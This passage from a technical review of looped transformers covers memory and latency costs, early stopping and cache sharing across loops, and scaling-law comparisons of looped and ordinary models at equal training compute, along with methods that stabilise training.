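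McLeish and colleagues instead removed some of TinyLlama's 22 layers. They kept four opening layers, eight to repeat and four closing ones, which left about 700 million parameters, or 73% of the original. They then continued training the model on mathematical text. Gradually increasing the average number of loops during this training took less compute to reach a given loss than using the full number from the start.

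McLeish and colleagues converted TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama into looped models with fewer parameters. After the same amount of additional training compute, the looped models did better on maths than the original models. This is one of the better results for loops, because both versions start from the same pretraining and the comparison counts training FLOPs. However, it leaves out the compute needed to run the models. With two loops, the converted TinyLlama already runs 24 layers per token, two more than the original, and with 32 loops it runs 264.

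Starting from trained weights also greatly reduces the training needed. In a separate test with Llama, McLeish and colleagues estimated that a looped model with random starting weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with one built from a trained model. Conversion can also work when few parameters are trained. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) taught a half-billion-parameter model to carry out one step of a task in each loop. Training 6 million added parameters worked almost as well as training 180 million (83.8% against 84.0%), and the model still worked on problems about one and a half times as deep as those with supervised steps. However, the task was narrow, so the result is weak evidence about general ability.

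### Memory, delay and batching

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Ouro-2.6B take up 5.2 gigabytes, compared with 16 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The KV cache can use up the memory this saves. For every token, the cache stores a key and a value each time a layer runs. In Ouro, the key and value are 2,048 numbers each, so together they take up 8 kibibytes. Ouro-1.4B runs 24 layers four times, so each token takes up 24 × 4 × 8 = 768 kibibytes. Ouro-2.6B needs twice that, so after 8,192 tokens its cache takes up about 12.9 gigabytes, two and a half times as much as its weights.

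An ordinary model with 192 distinct layers of the same kind would need an equally large cache. But the models Ouro competes with have far fewer layers. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, has 36. Many recent models also shrink the cache by letting several attention heads share keys and values, which Ouro doesn't do. On a long document, an ordinary model with three times the parameters may therefore need less total memory than Ouro.

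The cache matters even more on a server, which normally handles many requests in a batch. The chip can fetch each layer's weights once and apply them to every request, but each request has its own cache. With 60 gigabytes free for caches, a server could hold nine 8,192-token conversations with Ouro-1.4B, or 37 if it stored keys and values for only one loop. *LoopKV* (2026) found that, at the batch size that gave the highest throughput with contexts of this length, the cache accounted for 84% of the bytes the chip read to produce the next tokens.

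Loops also cause delay, because each one needs the output of the one before. A chip can spread a wide layer's arithmetic over thousands of processing units, but it can't run ordinary loops in parallel for the same token, however much hardware is added. Ouro-1.4B has to finish 96 layer computations in sequence for every token. Sharing weights doesn't reduce the amount of data the chip fetches, either. Ouro's layers are far too large for the chip's small, fast memory, so the chip has to fetch them again in each loop. For a single user, Ouro-2.6B reads about 20.8 gigabytes of weights per token, the same as an ordinary model with 10.4 billion parameters.

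Huang and colleagues measured how long their 1.6-billion-parameter models took to process a batch of eight long prompts. The ordinary four-layer model took 0.61 seconds. The looped model took 0.64 seconds with one loop, 1.06 with three and 1.48 with five, so each extra loop added about 0.2 seconds.

### Stopping early

Many tokens don't need every loop. Ouro has a small gate that estimates after each loop the probability λ that it should stop. The model stops once the accumulated probability,

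1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ),

passes a threshold that the operator chooses. Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to continue only while another loop would lower the loss by more than about 0.005 nats. With an average of 2.5 loops, Ouro-1.4B scored about 66% on MMLU, against 67.4% with all four. A much simpler rule, stopping when the vector hardly changes between loops, came within one or two points of the gate.

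Huginn can stop looping early without extra training. Geiping and colleagues stopped it when two successive loops gave almost the same probabilities for the next token, and its conversation score fell only from 5.63 to 5.56. It stopped an average of 3.5 loops sooner on high-school maths than on moral dilemmas, so the number of loops isn't a simple measure of how much reasoning a question needs. *LoopCD* (2026) found that early stopping nearly doubled Huginn's speed, from 5.1 to 10.1 tokens a second, and left its GSM8K score almost unchanged.

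These savings are harder to get when requests are batched. If one request stops after two loops and another needs four, the server must either wait or rearrange the batch while it runs. Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried reinforcement learning on Ouro, because the standard software for fast text generation is designed for models in which every token takes the same path. A token that stops early also produces no keys and values for the later loops, where the tokens after it would need them. Le and colleagues describe how Universal Transformers handle this by keeping the stopped token's last vector available while other tokens continue.

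Liu and colleagues, who work at Apple, found another use for the early loops. Their method is also called LoopCD, although it is separate from the one above. It compares the model's scores for each possible next token after the first loop, z₁, with those after the last, z_R, and pushes the prediction further in the same direction:

z′ = z_R + ω(z_R − z₁)

ω sets the strength of the push, which gives a little more support to tokens that gained support during the loops. This mostly affects choices between tokens with similar support. With the push adjusted to the model's uncertainty, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 61.9% to 73.3% with the same number of loops. A second version applies the same step to the internal vectors and adds almost no arithmetic.

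Liu and colleagues then halved the number of loops in Huginn and three other models. With LoopCD, the shortened models matched or beat the full models' average score on seven multiple-choice tests while using 22.5% to 48.2% fewer FLOPs. Huginn saved the most, but little of this saving was due to LoopCD. Halving Huginn's loops without LoopCD lowered its average by only 0.17 points, because its score had already levelled off by the halfway point.

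LoopCD makes up for halving the loops less reliably on problems that need more steps. Huginn scored 42.9% on GSM8K with 32 loops and 38.2% with 16, and LoopCD raised the 16-loop score only to 39.8%. On programming problems, LoopCD did make up the difference. Liu and colleagues calculated the FLOP savings but didn't measure running time, and they didn't test half the loops on Ouro, which has only four.

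### Sharing the cache between loops

The most direct way to shrink the cache is to keep the keys and values from one loop and reuse them in all the others. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Ouro while it was generating answers. Ouro scored 78.92% on GSM8K with the caches from all four loops, 78.85% with only the last loop's, and 18.7% with only the first loop's. One variant of Mixture-of-Recursions reuses the first loop's keys and values, so a model may be able to learn to work with them if it reuses them throughout training.

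Huang and colleagues explain when sharing should work. Suppose a token's vector settles at a fixed point z*, where another loop leaves it unchanged:

z* = F(z*; x)

Here F is the shared block and x is the input. Near this fixed point, the last few loops produce nearly the same keys and values, so one copy can replace the others. The early loops produce different ones, but if the block moves each new token towards its own fixed point, the error from using this copy for the early loops shrinks as the loops continue.

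Whether the vectors settle depends on how the model is trained. Huang and colleagues found that the vectors kept changing in a model trained with exactly five loops and a full backward pass. Sharing one cache across the loops raised that model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 21%. When the backward pass covered only the last two loops, sharing raised perplexity by at most 3%. Varying the number of loops during training also helped. In the 1.6-billion-parameter models, sharing cut the fixed-loop version's GSM8K score from 50.6% to 21.2%. The best version trained with varying loops stayed within 0.4 points of its full-cache average on the seven tests. Sharing reduced the cache to a third of its original size rather than a fifth, because the opening and closing layers already had only one copy.

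The same paper cites evidence that Ouro's performance collapses when the cache is shared across loops, which conflicts with Ouro's own results. The conflict may come from how the prompt is handled. Zhu and colleagues lost more than 10 points on GSM8K when they shared the cache while the model read the prompt, and Le and colleagues describe Ouro as keeping a separate cache for each loop at that stage. If those copies stay in memory afterwards, the fourfold saving applies only to the text that Ouro writes, and a long prompt would still take four times the memory.

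Sharing a cache across loops can hurt a model even when its vectors settle. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) found that Parcae, a model trained with varying numbers of loops, still got worse with a shared cache. Sharing shifted its vectors, so they settled at a different point.

Other methods keep part of the information from each loop. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model that stores one full cache plus the last 64 tokens for each later loop. With five loops and 4,096 tokens, it stores 4,096 + 4 × 64 entries per layer, which is 4.7 times fewer than the 5 × 4,096 in the full design. *LoopKV* either compresses the cache or reuses the final loop's cache, depending on the layer and loop. Reuse did less damage than heavy compression in 21 of the 24 layers in one of Ouro's later loops, but in none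 of the layers in an early loop, as the fixed-point account would predict.

A shared cache saves memory but leaves the arithmetic and the sequence of loops unchanged. Huang and colleagues also tried to skip the loops while the model processes its prompt, by training a small network to predict where the vectors would settle. This made prompt processing up to 1.79 times faster, but it lowered the largest model's average score by 4.5 points and its GSM8K score from 47.9% to 32.9%. The average score fell more in larger models. The loops can easily share a cache because the vectors settle at fixed points, but the model still seems to need most of its loops to reach those points.

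### When equal parameters is the right test

Comparing models at equal parameter count makes sense when memory for weights is scarce. Suppose a phone or laptop has 8 gigabytes free. At two bytes per parameter, Ouro-2.6B fits and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model doesn't. The remaining 2.8 gigabytes can hold about 1,800 tokens if each loop keeps its own cache, or 7,100 if the loops can share one. Loops are then useful for short questions from a single user, since the processor would often be waiting for data anyway and there are no other requests to batch.

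Even on such a device, models should be compared by their size in bytes. At four bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model needs only 4 gigabytes, less than Ouro-2.6B at 16 bits. A developer can compress Ouro too, but rounding may harm a looped model more than an ordinary one. *LoopKV* found that skipping the less important parts of the cache did more harm in looped models because each loop added nearly the same error again. Rounding errors in shared weights would also recur in every loop.

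Looping can also help in training when the connections between chips are slow. Geiping and colleagues point out that a looped model does more arithmetic per parameter, so chips exchange less data relative to the computation they do.

A company that serves millions of users from a data centre can spread the weights over several chips and share them among all the requests in a batch, so storing them costs little per user. Most of its costs come from arithmetic, cache and delay, and loops increase all three. For that company, Ouro-2.6B is in effect a model of about 10 billion parameters with a small file. The same applies to a developer deciding how to spend a training budget, who needs to know whether a looped model reaches a lower loss than an ordinary one for the same number of FLOPs.

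## Scaling laws fitted to recursive models at equal training compute

At equal training compute, the basic kind of recursive transformer predicts text slightly worse than an ordinary model. In a study from April 2026, Schwethelm and colleagues found that their models with four loops needed about 1.7 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss. This is consistent with *Parcae*, a study from the same month, although *Parcae* seems to point the other way because its models made the best use of a large training budget by looping more. The two studies compare looping with different alternative uses of the compute.

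### A test at fixed depth

Schwethelm and colleagues trained 116 models on educational web text, with one, two, four or eight loops. Every model had the effective depth of 20 layers described earlier, so the shared block shrank from 16 layers to 8, 4 or 2 as the number of loops grew. Models of the same width therefore do nearly the same arithmetic per token and can train on nearly the same number of tokens with a given compute budget, but those with more loops store fewer parameters. The small layer that feeds the original input into each loop adds 2% to 7% to the compute, which the researchers counted.

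The experiments covered several widths at each of six training compute budgets, from 4.64 × 10¹⁷ to 2.15 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so that each design could be compared at its best size. Looped models did best when they were wider than ordinary ones and trained on fewer tokens. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results, since the best learning rate was nearly the same for every design.

The table gives each design's loss at the largest budget, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how many times more compute the looped model used than an ordinary model would need for the same loss, calculated as explained below.

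| Loops | Unique parameters at the same width | Loss (nats) | Gap to ordinary model | Compute relative to ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 100% | 2.311 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 61% | 2.340 | 0.029 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.362 | 0.051 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 31% | 2.403 | 0.092 | 2.4 |

Across all six budgets, the gap was between 0.05 and 0.08 nats with four loops and between 0.09 and 0.12 with eight. It was wider at the smaller budgets and nearly the same at the two largest.

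### How much a loop is worth

The Chinchilla law has no term for loops, so Schwethelm and colleagues replace its parameter count, N, with an effective parameter count, N_eff. N_eff is the size of the ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same number of tokens.

The single-use layers do the same job in both kinds of model, so their parameters (N_once) count once. Those in the shared block (N_rec) count several times, by a factor that must equal 1 when there is one loop and can grow with r. A power of r is a simple choice that meets both conditions:

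N_eff = N_once + r^φ·N_rec

Putting this in place of N in the Chinchilla law gives

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps compared with adding separate blocks. If φ were 0, running the block again would use compute without lowering the loss. If φ were 1, running it four times would help as much as having four separate blocks, and looped and non-looped models would reach the same loss at equal training compute. The looped model would do better only if φ were above 1.

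The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At this value, a block looped four times counts as about 1.9 blocks (4^0.46), and one looped eight times counts as about 2.6. Doubling the loops doubles the block's compute but increases the number of blocks it counts as by only 38%.

The law explained 99.7% of the variation in loss at the best value of φ, compared with 98.6% when φ was fixed at 0 and 95.5% when it was fixed at 1. All three percentages are high because most of the variation comes from the size of the budget, while the designs differ by only about 0.1 nats. The result also held when Schwethelm and colleagues added models with effective depths of 18 and 24 layers, which gave a φ of 0.47.

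Their example of a 410-million-parameter model that performs like one with 580 million is easiest to follow in layers. Start with an ordinary model that has a billion parameters in 20 layers, or 50 million per layer. The four-loop model of the same width stores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers. That is 400 million parameters, or about 410 million with the layer that feeds in the original input. Its four single-use layers count once and its four shared layers count 1.9 times, so its effective size is

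4 + 1.9 × 4 ≈ 11.6 layers,

or about 580 million parameters. But every token still passes through 20 layers, so the developer pays for 20 and gets the performance of 11.6, which means using 20/11.6 ≈ 1.7 times the compute that an ordinary model would need.

### Converting the loss gap into compute

The measured losses provide a check on this figure. As explained earlier, the removable loss of ordinary models at their best size follows L − E = K·C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). With the constants that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted to their ordinary models, E is 1.56 and γ is 0.129. Suppose that a looped model and an ordinary model, both trained with compute C, reach losses of L_r and L₁. An ordinary model could then have matched the looped one with C/m, where

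m = ((L_r − E)/(L₁ − E))^(1/γ)

For four loops at the largest budget, this is (0.802/0.751)^7.7, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives the other values in the table, which are close to what the law with φ implies (1.3 for two loops and 2.2 for eight).

Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one larger pair of models, using about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for each, roughly 20 times the largest budget in their main experiment. The ordinary model reached a loss of 2.047 nats and the four-loop model 2.108. They point out that this gap of 0.061 is within the range they had seen at smaller budgets. However, a constant gap in loss is a growing disadvantage in compute, because less removable loss remains and each further reduction takes more compute. For this pair, the formula gives a compute disadvantage of about 2.5 times, or about 2 times using the fitted curve's loss for an ordinary model (2.06 nats)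 instead of the measured one.

If the disadvantage had stayed at 1.7 times, the gap should have narrowed to about 0.035 nats. The disadvantage may have grown, but the comparison also disfavored the looped model, because both models had the same width and trained on the same 47 billion tokens, while looped models in the main experiment did better when they were wider and trained on less text. Separate fits to the smaller and larger budgets suggest that the disadvantage instead shrinks slightly as the budget grows, with φ rising from 0.44 to 0.49.

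The conversion to compute is also rough. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that their experiments constrain A and B only loosely. Using measured losses avoids A and B, but the result still depends on E and γ. When they fitted the joint law to only the four smallest budgets, E was 1.85 instead of 1.57. With the constants from that fit, the figure at the largest main budget rises only from 1.7 to 1.9, but the figure for the larger pair doubles from 2.5 to 5. So 1.7 is a reasonable estimate at the scale of the main experiment, but 2.5 could easily be wrong.

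### Truncated backpropagation and hyperconnections

The value of φ depends on how developers build and train the model. Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the experiment at their four smallest budgets with two common changes. Both changes lowered the loss, but one raised φ and the other lowered it.

The first change was to run the backward pass through only the last half of the loops. This saved enough compute to train on about 31% more tokens, and the loss fell. But φ also fell, from 0.45 to 0.38, probably because the early loops no longer received an accurate training signal.

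Each loop improves the model less but also takes less compute to train, so the loss can still fall. A backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a shared block with four forward passes and two backward passes uses as much as (4 + 2 × 2)/3 ≈ 2.7 fully trained loops instead of four. In the 20-layer example, training now takes as much compute as 14.7 ordinary layers, and the model performs like one with about 10.8. Training therefore takes about 1.4 times the compute of an equally good ordinary model, instead of 1.7 times. The saving applies only to training, and the best models trained this way were also wider, so they take more compute to run.

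*Truncate or Not?*, published in October 2026, suggests that running fewer loops is a better way to save the same compute than training only the last few. The study used nearly the same design and training recipe but varied the numbers of forward and backward loops separately. Running eight loops and training the last two takes as much compute as running four and training them all, because a backward loop takes twice the compute of a forward loop (8 + 2 × 2 = 4 + 2 × 4). The models with four fully trained loops had a lower loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.009 to 0.028 nats. Truncation is therefore useful mainly to a developer who has already decided to run many loops.

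The second change added hyperconnections. The model carries two versions of each token's vector from loop to loop, instead of one, and mixes them between loops using a few learned weights. This raised φ from 0.45 to 0.65, which for four loops would cut the compute disadvantage from about 1.7 to 1.45. At some budgets, the models with two loops matched or beat the ordinary models.

But the ordinary models didn't have hyperconnections, which developers can also use between ordinary layers. Some of the improvement might therefore come from hyperconnections rather than looping. Schwethelm and colleagues expect this effect to be modest, citing evidence that hyperconnections help more between loops than between layers.

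### Knowledge and reasoning

Saunshi and colleagues found in their comparison at equal compute that loops make a model better at reasoning, so a disadvantage in text prediction might not matter. Schwethelm and colleagues scored their models on 18 tasks by the loss on the correct answer and fitted a separate φ for each kind of task. φ was 0.58 for factual questions answered from memory and 0.71 for questions about a passage. Loops help more on these tasks than in general text prediction, but still less than separate layers do.

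The higher value for factual questions is a little surprising, because if a model stores facts in its parameters, sharing parameters should hurt its performance on those questions the most.

On maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks, the results were too noisy to fit φ, because the differences between designs were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same design. The larger pair of models shows the pattern that Saunshi and colleagues would expect. With four loops, the loss was 0.081 nats higher on factual questions, 0.050 higher on reading comprehension and 0.028 higher on maths, and 0.005 lower on the simple reasoning tasks. But these figures come from one run of each model, and a difference of 0.005 is too small to count as an advantage.

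It is unclear whether a looped model can reason better than an ordinary one trained with the same compute. Models of this size may be too weak at maths to show a difference. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest training on text that contains more reasoning, which might make any difference measurable without more compute.

### Loops and data at fixed model size

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) asked in *Parcae* whether a developer should use extra compute to run more loops or to train on more text when the model's size is fixed.

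Looped models first had to become easier to train. In earlier designs, the vectors could grow from loop to loop until training failed. Parcae multiplies each number in the old vector by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new update, which keeps the vectors from growing out of control. In one test, a basic looped model trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, while Parcae did so at all five.

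For the main comparison, Prairie and colleagues trained models with 140 million parameters at six compute budgets and models with 370 million at three. They varied the average number of loops from 2 to 12 and reduced the number of tokens to keep the compute the same. The best number of loops rose with the budget, from 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 10 at 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for the smaller model.

They found that the best number of loops grows as C^0.40 and the best number of tokens as C^0.78, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 2.5 times as many loops and 6 times as many tokens. These increases fit within ten times the compute, even though 2.5 times 6 is 15, because the extra loops raise compute per token by much less than 2.5 times. Only the middle third of the layers repeats, and the backward pass skips about half the loops.

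Prairie and colleagues also trained Parcae models without loops at each budget, using all the compute to train on more text. They report that models with the best number of loops had a lower validation loss than models without loops. The table compares their scores on Core, a collection of standard language benchmarks. Its figures for tokens per parameter are rough estimates for the model without loops, calculated with the formula 6ND.

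| Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter without loops | Best number of loops | Core score with loops | Core score without loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 140 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 17 | 2 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| 140 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 34 | 4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| 140 million | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 68 | 6 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| 140 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 136 | 8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
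| 140 million | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 544 | 10 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 370 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 39 | 4 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 370 million | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 78 | 6 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| 370 million | 1.28 × 10²⁰ | 156 | 6 | 20.1 | 18.1 |

The looped models are clearly better only where the model without loops is trained on more than about 130 tokens per parameter, far above the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. A developer free to choose the model's size would have made it larger long before that point. The table therefore shows that loops can be a better use of compute than more training text for a model that is already too small for its compute budget.

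Parcae also did well in comparisons at equal parameter count. With eight loops, its 770-million-parameter model scored 25.1 on Core, nearly the same as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters (25.5). But because it repeats a third of its layers eight times, the compute needed to run it is closer to that of an ordinary model with 2.6 billion parameters.

### Why the two results agree

Prairie and colleagues compared looping layers with training on more text, while Schwethelm and colleagues compared it with adding parameters. For example, a developer might start with an ordinary model of 140 million parameters, a third of them in the middle layers. The developer could run the middle layers a second time, add the same number of new layers, or train on a third more text. Each option would raise training compute by a third. The table shows how much each would lower the loss, based on the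 constants from Schwethelm and colleagues.

| Use of the extra compute | Starting from 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Starting from 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the middle layers twice | 0.015 nats | 0.015 nats |
| Add new layers | 0.036 nats | 0.036 nats |
| Train on more text | 0.042 nats | 0.014 nats |

Schwethelm and colleagues found that new layers lower the loss more than twice as much as a second loop does at either budget. More text is the best option at the smaller budget, but its benefit shrinks as the model sees more of it, and at the larger budget a second loop helps slightly more than extra text. At that budget, looping is the best choice if the developer can't add layers, as Prairie and colleagues found. The figures are rough because the two groups trained their models differently, but the same reasoning applies whenever text has diminishing returns.

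*Truncate or Not?* confirms this with a single law fitted to looped and ordinary models with 58 to 919 million parameters. When model size is fixed, the best choice moves from no looping to two loops and then four as compute grows. The best number of loops eventually grows as C^0.24 and the number of tokens as C^0.76, where C is compute, so loops grow more slowly than Prairie and colleagues estimated. When model size can vary, ordinary models are best at every compute budget.

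When a developer fixes a model's size to fit a particular device, looping increases the compute and memory needed whenever the model runs. For a model about 2,200 numbers wide, Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that looping eight times with the same number of parameters takes 6.4 times as many FLOPs per token as the ordinary model. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could handle 16 conversations of 4,000 tokens at once with the looped model, compared with 105 with the ordinary one.

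### Two loops and the limit on further gains

The studies disagree more about the value of a second loop. Two loops are worth 1.38 blocks under the law of Schwethelm and colleagues and 1.91 under the constants in *Truncate or Not?*. At 1.91, a model with two loops needs only about 3% more compute than an ordinary one, which explains why the two-loop models in *Truncate or Not?* came so close to ordinary ones at equal compute.

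The difference may come from the ordinary models used for comparison. Those in *Truncate or Not?* have between 8 and 16 layers, so a second loop also makes up for a lack of depth. Schwethelm and colleagues always compare with an ordinary model with the full 20 layers, and they caution that values of φ measured against different baselines aren't comparable. Either way, two loops use training compute much more effectively than four or more. *How to Loop Your Transformer* also finds that two loops generally work better than four when training compute is limited.

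The benefit of further loops also levels off. With r^φ, a developer could make a small block as valuable as any large one by running it enough times. Schwethelm and colleagues describe this formula as an approximation for small numbers of loops. *Truncate or Not?* replaces it with one that has a ceiling. When training runs the backward pass through every loop, a block that runs r times counts as

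exp[1.11 × (1 − r^(−1.26))]

separate blocks. This gives 2.5 blocks for four loops and 2.8 for eight, and it can never exceed about 3. Eight loops then need about 2.4 times as much compute as an ordinary model with the same loss, and 16 loops need 4.3 times as much.

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) tested such formulas more directly. It fitted each one to models with up to eight loops and used it to predict the loss with 16. For ordinary dense models, counting every loop as a full new block, as Prairie and colleagues do, gave a typical error of 0.257 nats. The error was 0.031 for the power law and 0.009 for a formula with a ceiling. These results are good evidence against extending φ = 0.46 to dozens of loops.

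The ceiling was higher in mixture-of-experts models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the router, which can send a token to different experts in each loop, so repeating a layer can still bring in new parameters.

### How far the results extend

The joint law of Schwethelm and colleagues uses the same exponents, α and β, for every number of loops. Because it assumes that loops change only the constant, it can't be used to test whether the compute disadvantage of looping grows or shrinks with scale.

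Their separate fits for one loop and four loops are more informative. E is the same to two decimal places, and γ is 0.129 for one loop and 0.128 for four. The number of loops therefore seems to have almost no effect on the exponent within the range tested. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) likewise finds that sharing weights is not enough by itself to improve the exponent.

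But that range ends far below the compute used to train important models. Schwethelm and colleagues' largest pair used about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs per model. By the estimate given earlier, Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of modest size, took roughly 4,000 times as much, and frontier models take far more. Prairie and colleagues stopped at 1.28 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in their comparison of loops and text, and they note that their findings may not hold for larger models and compute budgets.

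Chen and colleagues trained a larger pair of mixture-of-experts models with equal compute, about 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs each. The ordinary model had 2.9 billion parameters and used 0.6 billion per token. The looped model had 1.3 billion and used 0.3 billion in each pass. With four loops, it matched the ordinary model on two reasoning benchmarks, averaging 36.5 against 36.4. Over all 14 benchmarks it scored 46.7 against 50.2, and on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, it scored only 27.1 against 39.8. Running it also took about 1.5 times as much compute. This pair differs too much from the earlier ones to extend their trend, but it shows the same split between reasoning and recall as the smaller language models of Saunshi and colleagues.

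Small errors in the exponent γ have large effects over such distances. Qwen3-8B's training compute was nearly 100,000 times the largest budget in Schwethelm and colleagues' main experiment. If γ were 10% lower for looped models than for ordinary ones, looped models would go from needing 1.7 times as much compute as ordinary models to needing more than 5 times as much over that range. If γ were 10% higher, they would end up needing only a little over half as much.

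## Conditions in which loops or extra depth come out ahead

The recursive transformers that needed 1.7 times the compute of ordinary ones used a fairly basic loop. Other researchers have changed what each loop adds to a token's vector and what it passes to the next. A few of their designs, with half the parameters, match or slightly beat ordinary transformers at about the same training compute. Most of the larger gains these researchers report come from models that also used more compute.

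### Why later loops add less

A transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. How fast the vector grows depends on whether successive updates point the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, work this out for a simplified network in which each loop multiplies the vector by the same matrix W and adds a small fraction c of the result. After r loops, the starting vector x₀ has become

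(I + cW)^r · x₀ = x₀ + r·cWx₀ + …

The main term contains the same update, cWx₀, r times over, so its length grows in proportion to r. Distinct layers with random weights would give updates in unrelated directions, and the length of their sum would grow only as √r. After 64 steps, the repeated updates add up to 64 times the length of one update, while the unrelated ones add up to about 8 times. Training doesn't remove the effect. In language models trained with eight loops, the updates from every loop but the last still pointed partly in the same direction.

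Most modern transformers rescale the vector when using it as each layer's input, so the updates stay about the same size while the vector itself grows. Each later loop therefore changes the vector by a smaller proportion.

Sharing weights also makes training less stable. A shared layer's gradient is the sum of the gradients from every loop, and every loop then uses the updated weights. If the gradients from r loops agree, the update can be r times as large and take effect r times, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepLoop*. Optimisers such as AdamW, which control the size of each update, largely remove the first factor of r but not the second. This may be one reason for the loss spikes that led Ouro's developers to cut its loops from eight to four.

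Looping has a further problem in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, where a router in each layer chooses which experts process a token. In *Looping Beyond Twice*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that when all loops share a router, each expert's workload hardly changes from loop to loop. If each token keeps going to the same experts, another loop adds computation without using more of the model's parameters.

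This seems to conflict with Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi's suggestion that loops work better in MoE models because tokens can visit different experts on each loop. But He and colleagues measured average workloads, which could stay the same while individual tokens switched experts. Their better evidence is that a nine-loop model had a perplexity of 18.62 with a separate router for each loop, against 19.83 with a shared router. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) suggests using the router's confidence as a guide, since the gains from looping are nearly exhausted when that confidence peaks.

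### Making each update smaller

The simplest remedy is to shrink the updates as the number of loops, r, rises. Loop-μP multiplies each update by 1/r, and by a further 1/√K if the shared block has K distinct layers. The best learning rate should then be the same for any number of loops.

Wang and colleagues tested this on models with 12, 24 and 48 distinct layers, trained on 10 billion tokens with up to eight loops, so the largest ran up to 384 layers per token. After the usual correction for the number of distinct layers, the best learning rate was 0.00125 in every case. Without the 1/r factor, the best rate for a 12-layer block fell to 0.00075 at eight loops, and with four or more loops training failed at rates of 0.003 and above. Loop-μP also gave the lowest loss of the four scaling rules they tried.

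DeepLoop makes a similar correction in a different kind of layer. It multiplies the old vector by s before adding the update f, then normalises the result:

x ← Norm(s·x + f(Norm(x))), with s = √(2Kr)

It also multiplies the initial weights by b = 1/√(8Kr). The ratio b/s controls how strongly a change in the weights affects the output. Each token receives 2Kr updates, because every layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. If the gradients from different loops agree fully, the total effect is proportional to

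2Kr · r · (b/s)² = 2Kr² / (4Kr)² = 1/(8K)

which no longer depends on r. An older rule called DeepNorm, designed for distinct layers, uses fourth roots instead of square roots. The same calculation then gives r/2, which grows with every loop.

Li and colleagues trained models with 12 and 24 distinct layers on 50 billion tokens. With three to seven loops, DeepLoop's loss was 0.015 to 0.028 nats lower than that of a standard looped model with the same number of loops. With one loop, their losses were almost equal. Each result comes from a single run. The two kinds of model also normalised their vectors at different points, so the gain isn't due to the new exponent alone.

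Neither study compares looped models with ordinary ones at equal FLOPs, but the DeepLoop results allow a rough estimate. Going from one loop to seven lowered the 24-layer model's loss from 2.626 to 2.528 nats and took about six times the training compute. An ordinary model could achieve a similar improvement with about twice the compute, according to the constants that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted.

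Better scaling might narrow the gap that Schwethelm and colleagues measured. If DeepLoop's gain carried over in full to their four-loop models, it would remove 30% to 55% of the 0.051-nat gap. Retuning the learning rate probably wouldn't help much, because Schwethelm and colleagues found that the best rate was nearly the same for all their designs.

Li and colleagues also applied DeepLoop to HRM, the small puzzle-solving model. HRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 36.5% to 39.75%, well beyond the variation between repeated runs. However, Li and colleagues got the 36.5% from their own rerun of HRM, and the new score is about the same as the 40.3% that HRM's developers originally published.

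### Half the parameters at about the same compute

*Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) reports one of the few cases in which a recursive model beats an ordinary one of the same effective depth. Both models do nearly the same arithmetic per token and train on the same text, so their training FLOPs are closely matched.

A Hyperloop Transformer runs its middle layers three times and carries four versions of each token's vector between loops. It mixes the four into one before each loop, then adds the middle layers' output back to each version in proportions that depend on the token. Some of the mixing weights are specific to each loop, so the loops can differ slightly. These additions take only 150,000 to 300,000 parameters.

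The table gives perplexities on held-out text, where lower is better. The looped models have between 49% and 59% of the ordinary models' parameters.

| Ordinary model's parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary | Ordinary with hyperconnections | Plain loops | Hyperloop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 238 million | 12.5 billion | 14.65 | 14.55 | 14.85 | 14.40 |
| 991 million | 50 billion | 10.19 | 10.07 | 10.02 | 9.65 |
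| 2.02 billion | 100 billion | 8.60 | 8.57 | 8.68 | 8.49 |
| 238 million | 100 billion | 12.15 | 12.16 | 12.56 | 12.19 |

Schwethelm and colleagues found that hyperconnections raised φ to 0.65, but had no ordinary models with hyperconnections to compare against. The fourth column adds these models, and Hyperloop beats them too in the first three rows, by 0.010, 0.043 and 0.009 nats.

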